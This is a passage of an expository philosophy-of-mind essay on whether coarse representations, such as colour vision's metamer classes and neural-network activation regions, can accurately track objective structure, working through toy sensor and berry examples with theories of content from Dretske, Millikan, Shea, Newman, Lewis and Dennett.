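# Whether coarse internal representations can track objective structure

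## The question and the concepts it needs

Minds and artificial neural networks sort the world into far fewer classes than the world contains. For example, two shirts can look exactly the same yellow although their dyes reflect light differently. The viewer's state is a *representation*, an internal state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. It is also *coarse*, because things that differ can produce the same state. All the things that produce that state form a *coarse class*. The viewer may be right about the shirts at low resolution, like someone who looks at crowds of 4,100 and 4,300 people and correctly puts both at "about four thousand". Or the shared yellow may exist only because human eyes happen to group light as they do, and the shirts have nothing in common that should be called yellow.

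Colour makes a good test case because the physics and physiology are well understood and the experts still disagree. Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, argue that colours are physical properties of objects, but think most colour scientists probably disagree. They quote the vision scientist Stephen Palmer, whose textbook describes colour as a psychological property of visual experience and not a property of objects or lights. Watkins and Shech (2025), in *The Metaphysics of Color*, still describe the view that objects have their colours independently of how anyone experiences them as a minority opinion. Researchers who study neural networks face a similar question when a network puts many different inputs into one internal class. The class may match some structure in the data, or it may reflect only the network's design and training.

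### Reflectance, cones and metamers

A surface's *reflectance profile* is the share of incoming light that it reflects at each wavelength. The light leaving a shirt at a given wavelength is the light falling on it at that wavelength multiplied by this share. The reflected light reaches three types of cone, the receptors for daylight vision, whose sensitivities peak at roughly 420, 534 and 564 nanometres. Each type responds to a broad band of wavelengths, and its response can only rise or fall. A lot of light at a wavelength where a cone is less sensitive can have the same effect as a little light where it is more sensitive, so the response of one cone doesn't show which wavelengths it absorbed. Together, the three types reduce the whole profile to three numbers.

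Surfaces with different reflectance profiles that look the same colour under a given light are *metamers*. Brainard and Stockman's *Colorimetry* defines metamers as physically different lights that look the same to an observer. The term extends to surfaces because the eye receives only the light they reflect.

A toy version shows the mechanism. Suppose that visible light had just two bands, short and long, and that the eye had a single sensor that adds up whatever light it receives. Surface A reflects 0.2 of the light in the short band and 0.6 in the long band, and surface B reflects 0.4 in both. Under equal light, one unit in each band, the readings are:

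- A: (1 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.6) = 0.8
- B: (1 × 0.4) + (1 × 0.4) = 0.8

Nothing further along in this visual system can separate A from B, because the difference is already gone. The coarse class is easy to write down. It contains every surface whose two shares add up to 0.8, from (0.8, 0) at one end to (0, 0.8) at the other, and the surfaces at those two ends reflect no light in common at all. What every member does share is the total. What the sensor loses is the split between the bands. (Uneven light would weight the bands differently and could pull A and B apart, a complication for a later section.)

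The real eye does the same thing with more numbers. If a reflectance profile is a list of 33 values, one for every 10 nanometres from 400 to 720, the three cone responses are three weighted sums of those values. That leaves 30 independent ways to change the profile without changing any cone's response. Byrne and Hilbert plot four very different profiles that match for a standard human observer under one standard light.

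Two surfaces picked at random from a landscape seldom match in colour, but when they do, the match is unreliable evidence that they are made of the same material. In *Frequency of metamerism in natural scenes*, Foster, Amano and colleagues (2006) recorded 50 rural and urban scenes in Portugal with a camera that measures the reflectance profile at each point. They drew 3,000 random points from each scene, compared all of the roughly 4.5 million pairs, and counted those that matched under one kind of daylight but differed under another. For the largest change of daylight they tried, these pairs made up between about one in a million and one in ten thousand of the total, depending on how large a difference they required. Among pairs that matched under the first daylight, the share was about 1 to 10 per cent. Foster (2025), in *Frequency of mismatching surface colors in the wild*, puts that share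 at 6 to over 60 per cent when sun and shadow move as they do outdoors.

Which surfaces look the same colour also depends on the observer. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* reports simulations of about 200 million pairs of surfaces. For observers with three cone types, about 6 pairs in 100,000 differed in colour by less than a small threshold. For observers with only two cone types, the share was roughly 14 to 21 times higher, depending on which type was missing. A sceptic about colour will cite this result, because the surfaces are the same in each case and only the observer has changed.

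### Concepts as directions and regions

Neural networks allow the same kind of analysis. Each unit in a layer has a level of activity, and together these levels define a point in *activation space*, which has one axis per unit. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that inputs producing similar patterns of activity lie near one another in this space. Large models have thousands of units in a layer, but two are enough to show how a concept can be represented in such a space.

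The usual instrument is a logistic classifier, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses to measure how far a concept is present in an internal state. It takes a weighted sum of the activities, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

Here v is the list of activities, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. If the weights are (10, 10) and the constant is −7, the state (0.2, 0.6) gives 10 × 0.8 − 7 = 1, so p ≈ 0.73. The state (0.4, 0.4) gives the same result. The state (0.2, 0.3) gives −2, so p ≈ 0.12. If the concept counts as present whenever p exceeds 0.5, it covers every state whose activities add up to more than 0.7.

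In the example, the weights define a direction, here the diagonal, and a state scores higher the further it lies along that direction. The cut-off then defines a region, which is everything on one side of a line. The arithmetic is the same as the two-band sensor's, and it also discards the split between the two numbers. A *probe* is a classifier that researchers train to read a given feature off a network's activations. Whether the network itself uses what the probe reads is a separate and often harder question.

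The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. Early support came from word representations, in which the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". But the strong version, that every concept is a direction, is false on present evidence. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle suits the days because it keeps Sunday next to Monday, while a straight line would put them at opposite ends. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

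Regions can be defined by clusters as well as by a cut-off along a line. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted thousands of bell-shaped clusters to the activations of two language models, so that each internal state could be described by its cluster and its position relative to that cluster's centre. Some clusters were narrow, holding little beyond a single word such as "in" across different contexts, while others were broad and covered a whole theme, such as films or emotions. When the researchers raised the number of clusters from 1,000 to 32,000, the proportion of narrow ones grew in both models, though one model's clusters remained mostly broad. The coarseness of regions defined this way therefore depends partly on the network and partly on the number of clusters chosen before fitting.

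### What "coarse" can mean

The word covers several shortcomings that are easy to run together, and each has its own remedy.

One way a representation can be coarse is by having few classes. The classifier above computes a sum to any number of decimal places, and then the cut-off reduces it to yes or no. This discards information that more labels would preserve.

Noise is strictly the reverse of coarseness, because one thing produces many states. For example, the sensor might give 0.79 for a shirt at one moment and 0.82 the next. But noise leads to coarseness, because a viewer with a noisy sensor has to treat nearby readings as equal and so lumps together surfaces that differ slightly. Averaging over many readings reduces the noise.

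The sensor can't distinguish surfaces A and B because its output has too few dimensions. Both surfaces would still read 0.8 even if the sensor were perfectly precise and had unlimited labels for its readings, and averaging readings wouldn't help. Telling the surfaces apart requires a second sensor with different sensitivities. For example, one that responds only to the long band would read 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

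Colour matches in real scenes involve both lack of dimensions and lack of precision. In their 50 scenes, Foster and colleagues found no two points whose colours, expressed as three numbers, were exactly equal, and they note that the chance of drawing such a pair is vanishingly small. Every match they counted was therefore within a threshold. Reducing the profile to three numbers brings some very different surfaces close together, and the eye is not precise enough to tell them apart.

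The phrase "low resolution" suggests a blurred photograph. Blur groups together things that are nearly alike. Noise does the same, and so does having few classes when the labels mark off intervals on a scale. Losing dimensions, however, can group things that are far apart, such as (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8). Byrne and Hilbert concede that surfaces that match in colour are "not just minor variants of each other". Anyone who defends colour vision as accurate at low resolution must therefore explain what such different surfaces have in common, and cannot answer that they are roughly alike.

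### Coarse is not the same as false

A coarse statement rules out fewer possibilities than a precise one, so it is less informative but, if anything, harder to get wrong. For example, "The table is between 1 and 2 metres long" is true of a table 1.3 metres long and of one 1.9 metres long, while the more precise "The table is 1.62 metres long" is false of both.

The same holds for internal states, but a state's accuracy depends on its *content*, what it represents as being the case, and we cannot tell a sensor reading's content from the reading alone. A reading of 0.8 is accurate about both A and B if it means that the surface's two shares add up to 0.8. If it means that the surface reflects 0.4 in each band, it is accurate about B but wrong about A. The physical facts about the sensor and the surfaces are the same under both interpretations. Choosing between them requires a theory of content,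 the subject of the next section.

The viewer's state is also distinct from the conclusions the viewer draws from it. Someone who sees the two shirts as the same yellow and infers that they contain the same dye has made a mistake. That does not make the colour experience mistaken, unless its content was about dyes.

### Two senses of "objective"

The *target domain* of a set of internal states is the things or features that those states have the job of representing. In this report, a fact about the target domain is *objective* if it holds no matter who represents it, and would hold even if nobody did. For example, it is an objective fact that A's two shares add up to 0.8, since this is true of the shirt even in a closed wardrobe. Byrne and Hilbert illustrate the point with a household thermostat, which detects that a room is below 65°F only if someone has set the dial correctly, even though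 the room's temperature does not depend on the dial.

People often use "objective" in a stronger sense, for classes that a scientist would have reason to pick out without knowing anything about the observer. This report calls such classes *independently motivated*. The elements of the periodic table qualify, but the parcels that fit through a particular letterbox do not. Whether a parcel belongs to that class depends on its size and shape, which would be the same if nobody had cut the slot, but nobody would think of sorting parcels this way without having seen the letterbox.

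Colours may well be like those parcels. Byrne and Hilbert identify colours with types of reflectance, which they say are "quite uninteresting" to physics, though an object's having one is "a plain matter of fact". They compare these types to the classes defined by the Standard Observer of 1931, which is based on measurements of how people match colours. For a given light, it sorts all possible reflectance profiles into classes that a physicist would find a jumble. But rubies and garnets would have belonged to their classes even if humans had never evolved. The same point answers the sceptic who pointed to observers with fewer cones. A different eye picks out different classes, as a wider letterbox would, but the members of each class can still share some physical feature.

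The reply does show that yellow surfaces share an objective feature, but this is a weak result. Any sorting device, however arbitrary, defines a class of things that would trigger it under fixed conditions, and membership of that class is objective. Independent motivation is a much stricter test, and a class can fail it even if no one has represented anything falsely. A philosopher who insists that yellow is objective and a physicist who finds no use for it may therefore not disagree.

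A network's cluster can also meet one standard but not the other. One cluster that Shafran and colleagues found centres on the word "National", and a linguist could collect the uses of that word without knowing about the model. Another network might group otherwise unrelated texts that call for the same next word. That class would be objective, because each text really would call for that word, but a linguist would probably never have thought to collect it.

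## What makes a coarse state accurate about something

Whether the two-band sensor is right about both shirts depends on what its reading of 0.8 means, which closer inspection of the shirts won't reveal. A theory of content has to explain that meaning without relying on an interpreter who assigns it, because the meaning of the interpreter's own states would then need explaining too.

### How much a grouping keeps

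Suppose two birds each meet four equally common kinds of berry. The chance that a berry is sweet is 0.9 for kind 1, 0.8 for kind 2, 0.2 for kind 3 and 0.1 for kind 4. Each bird has only two internal states for berries, so it has to lump kinds together. The first bird lumps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The second lumps 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Their states are equally coarse, but the first bird's are a much better guide to sweetness.

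*Mutual information* puts a number on the difference. It is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For an outcome with probability p, the uncertainty is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This equals 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 when the outcome is certain either way. The mutual information between a bird's state and sweetness is the uncertainty before the state is known minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

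I(state; sweetness) = h(overall chance) − average of h(chance given each state)

Half of all the berries are sweet, since (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.5, so the bird starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a berry is sweet. A bird that could tell all four kinds apart would still have an average uncertainty of (0.469 + 0.722 + 0.722 + 0.469) / 4 ≈ 0.595 bits. Its states would carry 1 − 0.595 = 0.405 bits about sweetness. No grouping of the kinds can carry more, because merging kinds cannot add information.

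For the first bird, berries of kinds 1 and 2 produce one state, and a berry in that class is sweet with probability (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. In the other class the probability is 0.15. Both give h ≈ 0.610, so the bird keeps 0.390 bits. The same steps work for every way of pairing the kinds:

| Grouping | Chance of sweetness in each class | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information kept (bits) | Share of 0.405 |
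|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.610 | 0.390 | 96% |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 2% |
| {1,4} and {2,3} | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0% |

The first bird has half as many states as there are kinds but loses only 4 per cent of the information, because the kinds it groups together hardly differ in how often they are sweet.

Suppose the outcome is instead whether a berry contains a stone, and the chance is 0.9 for kind 1, 0.2 for kind 2, 0.8 for kind 3 and 0.1 for kind 4. These are the old numbers with kinds 2 and 3 swapped, so the results swap too. Grouping {1,3} and {2,4} now keeps 96 per cent of the information, and grouping {1,2} and {3,4} keeps 2 per cent. A grouping therefore preserves structure only with respect to some feature, and a state is accurate only relative to a target. The first bird's coarse states are good if they are about sweetness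 but nearly worthless if they are about stones.

Mutual information doesn't determine what a state is about, since it can be calculated for sweetness, stones, the season or the colour of the leaves. High mutual information doesn't make a state accurate either. Suppose a second bird is miswired, so that the state that makes it eat comes on for kinds 3 and 4. Its states carry the same 0.390 bits about sweetness as the first bird's, but if that state means "sweet", it is wrong about 85 per cent of the berries it picks.

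### Covariation and the widening trap

The simplest theory of content is that a state represents whatever it varies with. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave this idea a strict form. A signal carries the information that something is F if the probability that it is F is exactly 1 given the signal, but lower given only what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading guarantees that there is. The connection must also be lawful, not coincidental. Such information is objective in the sense defined earlier, since it would exist even if nobody were there to use it.

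Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a berry is red (0.91) and the information that it is ripe (0.91), but not the information that it is red and ripe, because the chance of both might be below 0.9. In a chain of copies, each copy could meet the threshold with respect to the one before it, and the last could still fail to meet it with respect to the original. Lastly, any lower threshold seemed arbitrary to him. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones doesn't know that the ball is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

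In *Probability and information*, Suppes thought the requirement was a mistake, but not one that undermined Dretske's general plan. Dretske defended it by arguing that some conditions count as fixed, so a voltmeter can carry information even though its spring might one day snap.

The first bird wants sweet berries, but on this definition its state does not carry the information that a berry is sweet, because the probability of sweetness is only 0.85. The state does carry the information that the berry is of kind 1 or kind 2, provided the bird never confuses the kinds.

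Dretske argued that recognising something consists in throwing information away, so he regarded coarse states as the start of classification rather than as defective. A program that reads the letter A has to discard the letter's size, colour and orientation. If it passed all of this along, it would have recognised nothing. In the same way, the experience of an apple in a bowl includes its redness and the orange next to it, while the belief that it is an apple leaves these out.

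But a list can always get longer. Suppose that the bird's state also comes on for a red glass bead. This looks like an error, until someone proposes that the state represents kind 1, kind 2 or a bead, and then it is right again. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the case of a person who takes an odd-looking fox for a dog. If the state means "dog or brown furry object", there was no mistake, and if the list also takes in shaggy sheep seen in poor light, there never will be one. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Probability makes it worse, because "C₁ or C₂" is always at least as likely as C₁ alone:

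P(C₁ or C₂ | state) ≥ P(C₁ | state)

A theorist who looks for what the state indicates most reliably will therefore tend to pick the wider class. According to *Teleological Functionalism*, content could then become massively disjunctive and error impossible.

It is easy to explain away a coarse state's errors by widening its content. When the content is narrow, adding "or a bead" to cover an error is obviously ad hoc. But a coarse class, such as the surfaces that look yellow, already contains surfaces with very different reflectance profiles, so one more odd member is hard to notice. A philosopher who answers each alleged colour illusion by widening yellow can never be refuted, but only because the claim that colour experience is accurate no longer rules anything out.

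Dretske used learning to explain misrepresentation. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, correcting mistakes, until some structure in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. This training gives the structure the function of indicating birds. If the child later points at an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure has misrepresented the aeroplane, just as blue ink on a map still means water where the map-maker has mistakenly put it on dry land. Training also helps explain why a concept represents one property and not another that always accompanies it. All water contains oxygen, but a child who has learnt the concept of water doesn't apply it to rust or air, which also contain oxygen.

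The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the child would probably have said "bird" to an aeroplane during the lessons too, if one had flown past. If so, the structure responded to birds-or-aeroplanes both during the lessons and after them. The natural answer is that the teacher would have corrected the child. That may well be right, but it makes accuracy depend on what the training was for rather than on what the state varied with. Nobody trained the human eye to group light as it does, so colour vision would need some other source of correction.

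### Functions

Evolution is an obvious candidate for what sets the standard of accuracy. Teleological theories hold that a state's content is what should cause the state, even if something else sometimes does. They get this "should" from biological function, in the sense that a heart should pump and is defective if it doesn't.

Ruth Millikan, whose theory Shea sets out in detail, starts from how a state is used rather than what causes it. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. The dance means that there is nectar at that spot because the presence of nectar where such dances sent earlier bees explains why flying there helped them survive and reproduce. If there is no nectar, the dance is wrong, and it would still be wrong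 if most dances were. A dance can have the function of sending bees to nectar even if it rarely does so, just as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs although few ever do.

If the first bird's ancestors did well by eating whatever produced the state because those berries were full of sugar, then on Millikan's definition the state's content is something like "sweet berry here". The state is wrong when a bead produces it, and widening the class to include beads doesn't remove the error, since beads never fed the bird's ancestors. It is also wrong when a sour berry of kind 1 produces it, even though the bird's eyes work perfectly and the bird puts the berry in the right class. The state is therefore wrong 15 per cent of the time on Millikan's definition, although it was never wrong about kinds on Dretske's.

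The theory struggles when several descriptions fit the history equally well. A frog's tongue darts at flies, but also at dark pellets on a wire. Fodor argued that if every little black thing in the frog's past was a fly, natural selection can't determine whether the frog's state means "fly" or "little black thing". Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that being small and black never nourished a frog. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out every alternative. Shea finds no reason to prefer "fly" to "flying nutritious object", and says only that the state represents something "flyish". PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* lists this failure to determine functions, and therefore contents, as the main objection to this family of theories.

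Karen Neander held instead that content concerns the properties that an animal's detectors respond to and can discriminate. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet correctly represents a little black thing, and it misrepresents only when something inside it goes wrong. Shea objects that this explains too little, because when a frog moves to a place full of pellets and starves, we want to say that it took the pellets for food.

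Neander's and Millikan's approaches can give the same colour state different contents. If two surfaces produce the same state because the eye can't separate them, Neander's approach favours a content that is true of both. Millikan's favours whatever made the response useful, which might be true of only one surface and might not be a colour at all. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, which enjoy the red of the setting sun, climb hills to see it, and so escape the snorfs that hunt in the valleys at dusk. He thought it obvious that kimus represent red. Shea accepts that, if kimus are simple enough, they represent the snorf-free direction, even though no living kimu has ever met a snorf.

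Biological function also fits learnt states badly. Someone who learns a loon's song by ear uses a mechanism that evolved for finding patterns in general, which doesn't determine whether the new state represents loons, one particular loon, or a pattern of sound. Shea therefore widens the idea of function to *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system reliably produces in varied conditions and that evolution, learning or the organism's own survival has reinforced. He also includes outcomes that a designer intended. A state then represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system achieves those outcomes. The frog's state also correlates with a pattern of light on the retina, but that correlation helps explain how the frog gets food only because the pattern correlates with flies.

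Shea also rules out contents that are just lists. If frogs in one region have lived on three species of fly, he doesn't allow the content "species A, B or C", because such a disjunction is a poor candidate for causally explaining why the reflex survived. The rule blocks most attempts to widen a class, but it assumes that we can tell a real category from a list, which is the point in dispute when the class is coarse.

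Philosophers disagree about how much progress these theories have made. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation with three philosophers who said it was accepted wisdom at Rutgers that no one had properly solved the disjunction problem. The blogger disagreed and thought the theories had made important progress.

### Structural correspondence

A map represents in a different way. No single dot on it resembles a town, but the distances between the dots match the distances between the towns. Shea defines such a *structural correspondence* as a mapping f from internal states to things in the world that preserves a relation. For any two states a and b,

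V(a, b) if and only if H(f(a), f(b))

where V is a relation between states, such as being close together on the paper, and H is a relation between things, such as being close together on the ground. Chris Swoyer and others speak of structural representation when the relation between the states itself represents the relation between the things. Robert Cummins is one of those whom Shea cites as thinking that a correspondence can be enough for content on its own. (Paul Churchland has built an account of colour experience on a related idea.)

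One attraction is that a new state can get its content from its position among other states. An unlabelled dot on a map refers to a place because of where it lies among the other dots, even if nobody has used it to find that place.

In Shea's definition, each state maps to one thing. A coarse state covers many things, so it has to map to a whole class, and a relation between classes may not hold among their members. Suppose that each bird prefers the berries in its first class to those in its second, and that this preference should mirror which berries are more likely to be sweet. There are four comparisons between a member of one class and a member of the other. For the bird that groups {1,2} above {3,4}, all four hold, since 0.9 and 0.8 both exceed 0.2 and 0.1. For the bird that groups {1,3} above {2,4}, one fails, because kind 3 is sweet far less often than kind 2. The first bird's preference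 is accurate, although it doesn't rank kind 1 against kind 2. An ordering of coarse states is therefore "accurate at low resolution" if it holds for every pair of things drawn from the two classes.

Shea's main example is *place cells*, brain cells in the rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in one part of its enclosure. Individually, the cells are detectors, and a theory of covariation or function could explain what they represent. But cells for neighbouring places also tend to activate each other, even while the rat is resting. Before the rat moves, its cells often fire in a sequence that matches the route it is about to take. On the evidence Shea reviews, rats seem to use these sequences to choose shorter routes to food. He concludes that the tendency of two cells to fire together represents the nearness of two places.

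Besides a match, he requires that the rest of the brain be sensitive to the relation between the states, that the relation in the world matter to the animal's tasks, and that the match directly help explain the animal's success. Vervet monkeys' alarm calls fail this test. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and one could order the calls to match how high off the ground each predator usually is. But a monkey that hears the eagle call doesn't compare it with the other calls, so the ordering represents nothing.

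No correspondence in a real brain is exact, so Shea lets an approximate one count. The timing of two cells could then stand for "quite far apart" or for "22.4 centimetres apart". To decide between such readings, Shea asks how the rat's success would change if the correspondence became more or less accurate. If small errors of distance spoil the rat's routes, the finer reading is the better candidate. A coarse reading is right where only coarse differences affect success. The resolution of the content thus depends on the animal's tasks as well as its wiring, which supports the claim that a state can be coarse without being mistaken.

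### Newman's objection

Requiring a coarse state to match the structure of what it represents rules out almost nothing by itself. The mathematician Max Newman showed this in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), a reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that perception gives us knowledge only of the structure of the external world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members has relations among them with any structure one likes. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that if we claim only that some relations with a given structure exist, the claim is guaranteed by logic as long as the world contains enough things, so all we can discover about the world is how many things it contains. *Structural Representation Again* (2013) observes that physics would then be only counting, and rejects this as incredible.

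It takes a minute to see how the trick works. Give a bird four states, a, b, c and d, in descending order of appetite, and wire them to the berries at random, so that kind 3 produces a, kind 1 produces b, kind 4 produces c and kind 2 produces d. The order of the states has nothing to do with sweetness. But now define a relation R on the kinds by listing the pairs

(3,1), (3,4), (3,2), (1,4), (1,2), (4,2)

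The bird's states mirror R perfectly because we chose R after seeing the states. Any other wiring would have mirrored some other list of pairs, so the states can't be wrong. This is the widening trap again, applied to pairs instead of things. Shea remarks that, by the same method, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the towns, mountains and rivers of India before anyone surveyed the country.

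Some philosophers reply that only real relations count, and that "sweeter than" is real whereas R is fabricated. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* recounts that Newman anticipated this reply and argued that it would force his opponents to sort relations into important and trivial ones, which is much harder to defend than sorting them into real and fictitious ones. The paper also offers a way around this objection based on timing. Other things being equal, a construct derived from an earlier theory ranks below that theory. This seems to be the right diagnosis for the berries, because we measured sweetness without looking at the bird but could write down R only by copying the bird's states. However, this difference concerns how we came to know the relations, and on the set theorist's view the pairs in R existed before we wrote them down.

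Others say that Newman attacked a weaker claim than the one Russell needed. Russell held that people perceive some relations directly. If they do, we are not free to choose every relation after the fact. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings of the dispute. On one, we know only that some relations make our theory true, which does reduce to a claim about how many things there are. On the other, we know the structure of the relations among things but not which relations they are, which Lutz considers far from trivial.

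For minds, the more convincing reply is Shea's requirement of use. A relation between states has to affect what the animal does, and the corresponding relation in the world has to affect whether the animal succeeds. R fails this requirement because a berry's place in that list makes no difference to whether it feeds or harms the bird. The Survey of India was worth its enormous cost because distances on the ground mattered to the colonial government, and the maps turned them into distances on paper that an official could read at a glance. The pebbles neither captured a relation that mattered nor made one easy to read. Shea needs only facts about a particular animal, not a general theory of which relations are real.

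On this view, the correspondence alone does not make a state accurate, and it is open to question how much it contributes. Artiga (2026) similarly defines a structural representation as a mechanism that uses a correspondence to accomplish a task, then argues that on any interpretation it is unclear whether the notion can play the role recent theorists have given it. Defenders of covariation must also address Newman's objection, which *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) generalises to every causal theory of perception.

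### Natural properties

Shea's rule against lists and the restriction to real relations both assume that some groupings are better than others, independently of any animal. David Lewis tried to explain why. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he treats a property as a class of things, which may be actual or merely possible. Four kinds of berry give 2⁴ = 16 classes of kinds, including the empty class and the class of all four, and each counts as a property in this sense. Kinds 1 and 2 therefore share a property, and so do kinds 1 and 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes his complaint that "too much structure is no better than none".

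Lewis therefore picked out a small set of *natural* properties, which account for real similarities and for what things can cause. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how simply one can build them from this set. He used naturalness in his accounts of laws, causation and mental content. For content, it works as a tie-breaker. If "sweet" and "sweet, or a glass bead on a Tuesday" fit a bird's behaviour equally well, the bird's state represents "sweet", the more natural property.

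This is a good answer to the cruder forms of widening, but the berries show its limits. We can't work out which grouping is natural from the probabilities alone, because that depends on what the berries are. Suppose that kinds 1 and 4 belong to one genus and kinds 2 and 3 to another. A botanist would then group {1,4} and {2,3}, which keeps no information about sweetness or stones, since each class has a probability of 0.5 for both. The bird that groups {1,2} and {3,4} mixes the two genera but is an excellent judge of sweetness. The best grouping also changes when the outcome changes from sweetness to stones, although the natural grouping stays the same.

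Naturalness therefore seems to explain which classes are independently motivated, in the sense of the previous section, but not which states are accurate. Byrne and Hilbert could accept that types of reflectance are not very natural and still hold that colour experience is accurate about them.

Some philosophers doubt that there is any such ranking of properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes the view that the ranking only projects human interests onto the world. If this view is right, naturalness can't help separate classes that match the world from classes that reflect the sorter, because naturalness itself would reflect human interests. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) examines whether variants of Lewis's accounts, including his account of reference, can do without perfectly natural properties.

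### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) defends beliefs, which he had compared to centres of gravity. Some critics thought centres of gravity were obviously real, while others thought they were obviously useful fictions. Dennett used compression as his test, counting a pattern in some data as real if there is a description of the data shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Patterns on this account don't depend on an observer, but they come in degrees. Tyler Millhouse's checkerboard images, on the website Geometry Matters, illustrate the idea. Each image takes up 65 kilobytes uncompressed. The clean board compresses to 1 kilobyte, increasingly noisy versions to 19, 30, 46 and 58, and the noisiest doesn't compress at all.

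We can run the test on the berries. Take 1,000 of them and record whether each is sweet. Item by item, the record takes 1,000 bits. Now let the reader of the record know each berry's kind. (Martínez and a co-author derive a criterion of this conditional sort, in which the length of a description depends on what is already at hand.) The record then needs about as many bits per berry as there is uncertainty left, plus the cost of stating how often each class is sweet. Suppose that stating each frequency takes 10 bits, and ignore the few bits needed to name the grouping:

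| Grouping | Bits for 1,000 berries | Bits for 10,000 berries |
|---|---|---|
| none (item by item) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 610 + 20 = 630 | 6,098 + 20 = 6,118 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 993 + 20 = 1,013 | 9,928 + 20 = 9,948 |
| all four kinds separate | 595 + 40 = 635 | 5,955 + 40 = 5,995 |

At 1,000 berries, Dennett's test shows, as we would hope, that the first grouping marks a real pattern in sweetness and the second doesn't. It also slightly favours the coarse grouping over the full list of kinds, because the gain from telling kind 1 from kind 2 is still too small to justify specifying two more frequencies. A coarse grouping can therefore be the best response to limited data, which Lewis's ranking of properties doesn't show. If the record is about stones, the test correctly gives the opposite result for each grouping.

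At 10,000 berries, separating all four kinds now gives the shortest description, but even the grouping {1,3} and {2,4} saves 52 bits, so it counts as real too. That grouping was always slightly informative, and with enough data any slight regularity saves more bits than it takes to describe. A yes-or-no test is therefore too lenient, and it is more useful to measure how much each grouping saves. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) takes its title from this kind of worry.

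Whether a grouping makes sense also depends on what the description is for. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that Dennett considers patterns in one particular signal. If the aim is only to reproduce the statistics, randomness is easy to compress, since one can model a coin toss by tossing a coin. The review mentions a technique for building the smallest model that keeps all the available predictive power. For the berries, such a model would merge no kinds, because 0.9 and 0.8 are different predictions. Grouping 1 with 2 makes sense only for someone willing to give up a little accuracy for a simpler set of states, and the facts about the berries don't determine how much accuracy to give up.

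*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science undermines Dennett's reading of high-level models as compressed data. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes instead that a system really has a pattern if a short program can interpret it faithfully as having that pattern. This criterion barely separates groupings of only four kinds, because every program for them is short, but it is much more effective against Newman's trick. A program can rank a million surfaces by how much light they reflect with one rule and a way of measuring. An arbitrary ranking, made up to suit whatever states an animal happens to have, typically takes about 18 million bits to write down.

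## Colours as types of surface reflectance

If colour experience is accurate about surfaces, some property of surfaces must make it accurate. Reflectance is the natural candidate. When the sun goes in, a shirt keeps its reflectance profile, and its apparent colour also changes little (*colour constancy*, discussed in a later section). David Hilbert, in *Color and Color Perception* (1987), identifies colour with reflectance and calls his position "anthropocentric realism". It is realist because surfaces reflect light as they do whether or not anyone is looking, and anthropocentric because human eyes determine which surfaces people group together.

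### From single profiles to sets of profiles

Hatfield (1992), in *Color Perception and Neural Encoding*, reads the 1987 book as equating a surface's colour with its individual reflectance profile. On this reading, two shirts with different profiles differ in colour, even if they look exactly alike. The viewer can't tell which of many similar-looking colours each shirt has, but isn't wrong about either one.

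What the viewer can tell is coarser. Jakab, in *Reflectance physicalism about color*, credits Hilbert with the idea of a *triplet of integrated reflectances*, which is the surface's reflectance averaged over the range of each of the three cone types. For a simplified example, divide the spectrum into six bands and let each cone type average two neighbouring bands, ignoring the overlap between real cones:

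| Surface | Short | Middle | Long | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 |
| Q | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 |

P and Q differ in every band but have the same triplet.

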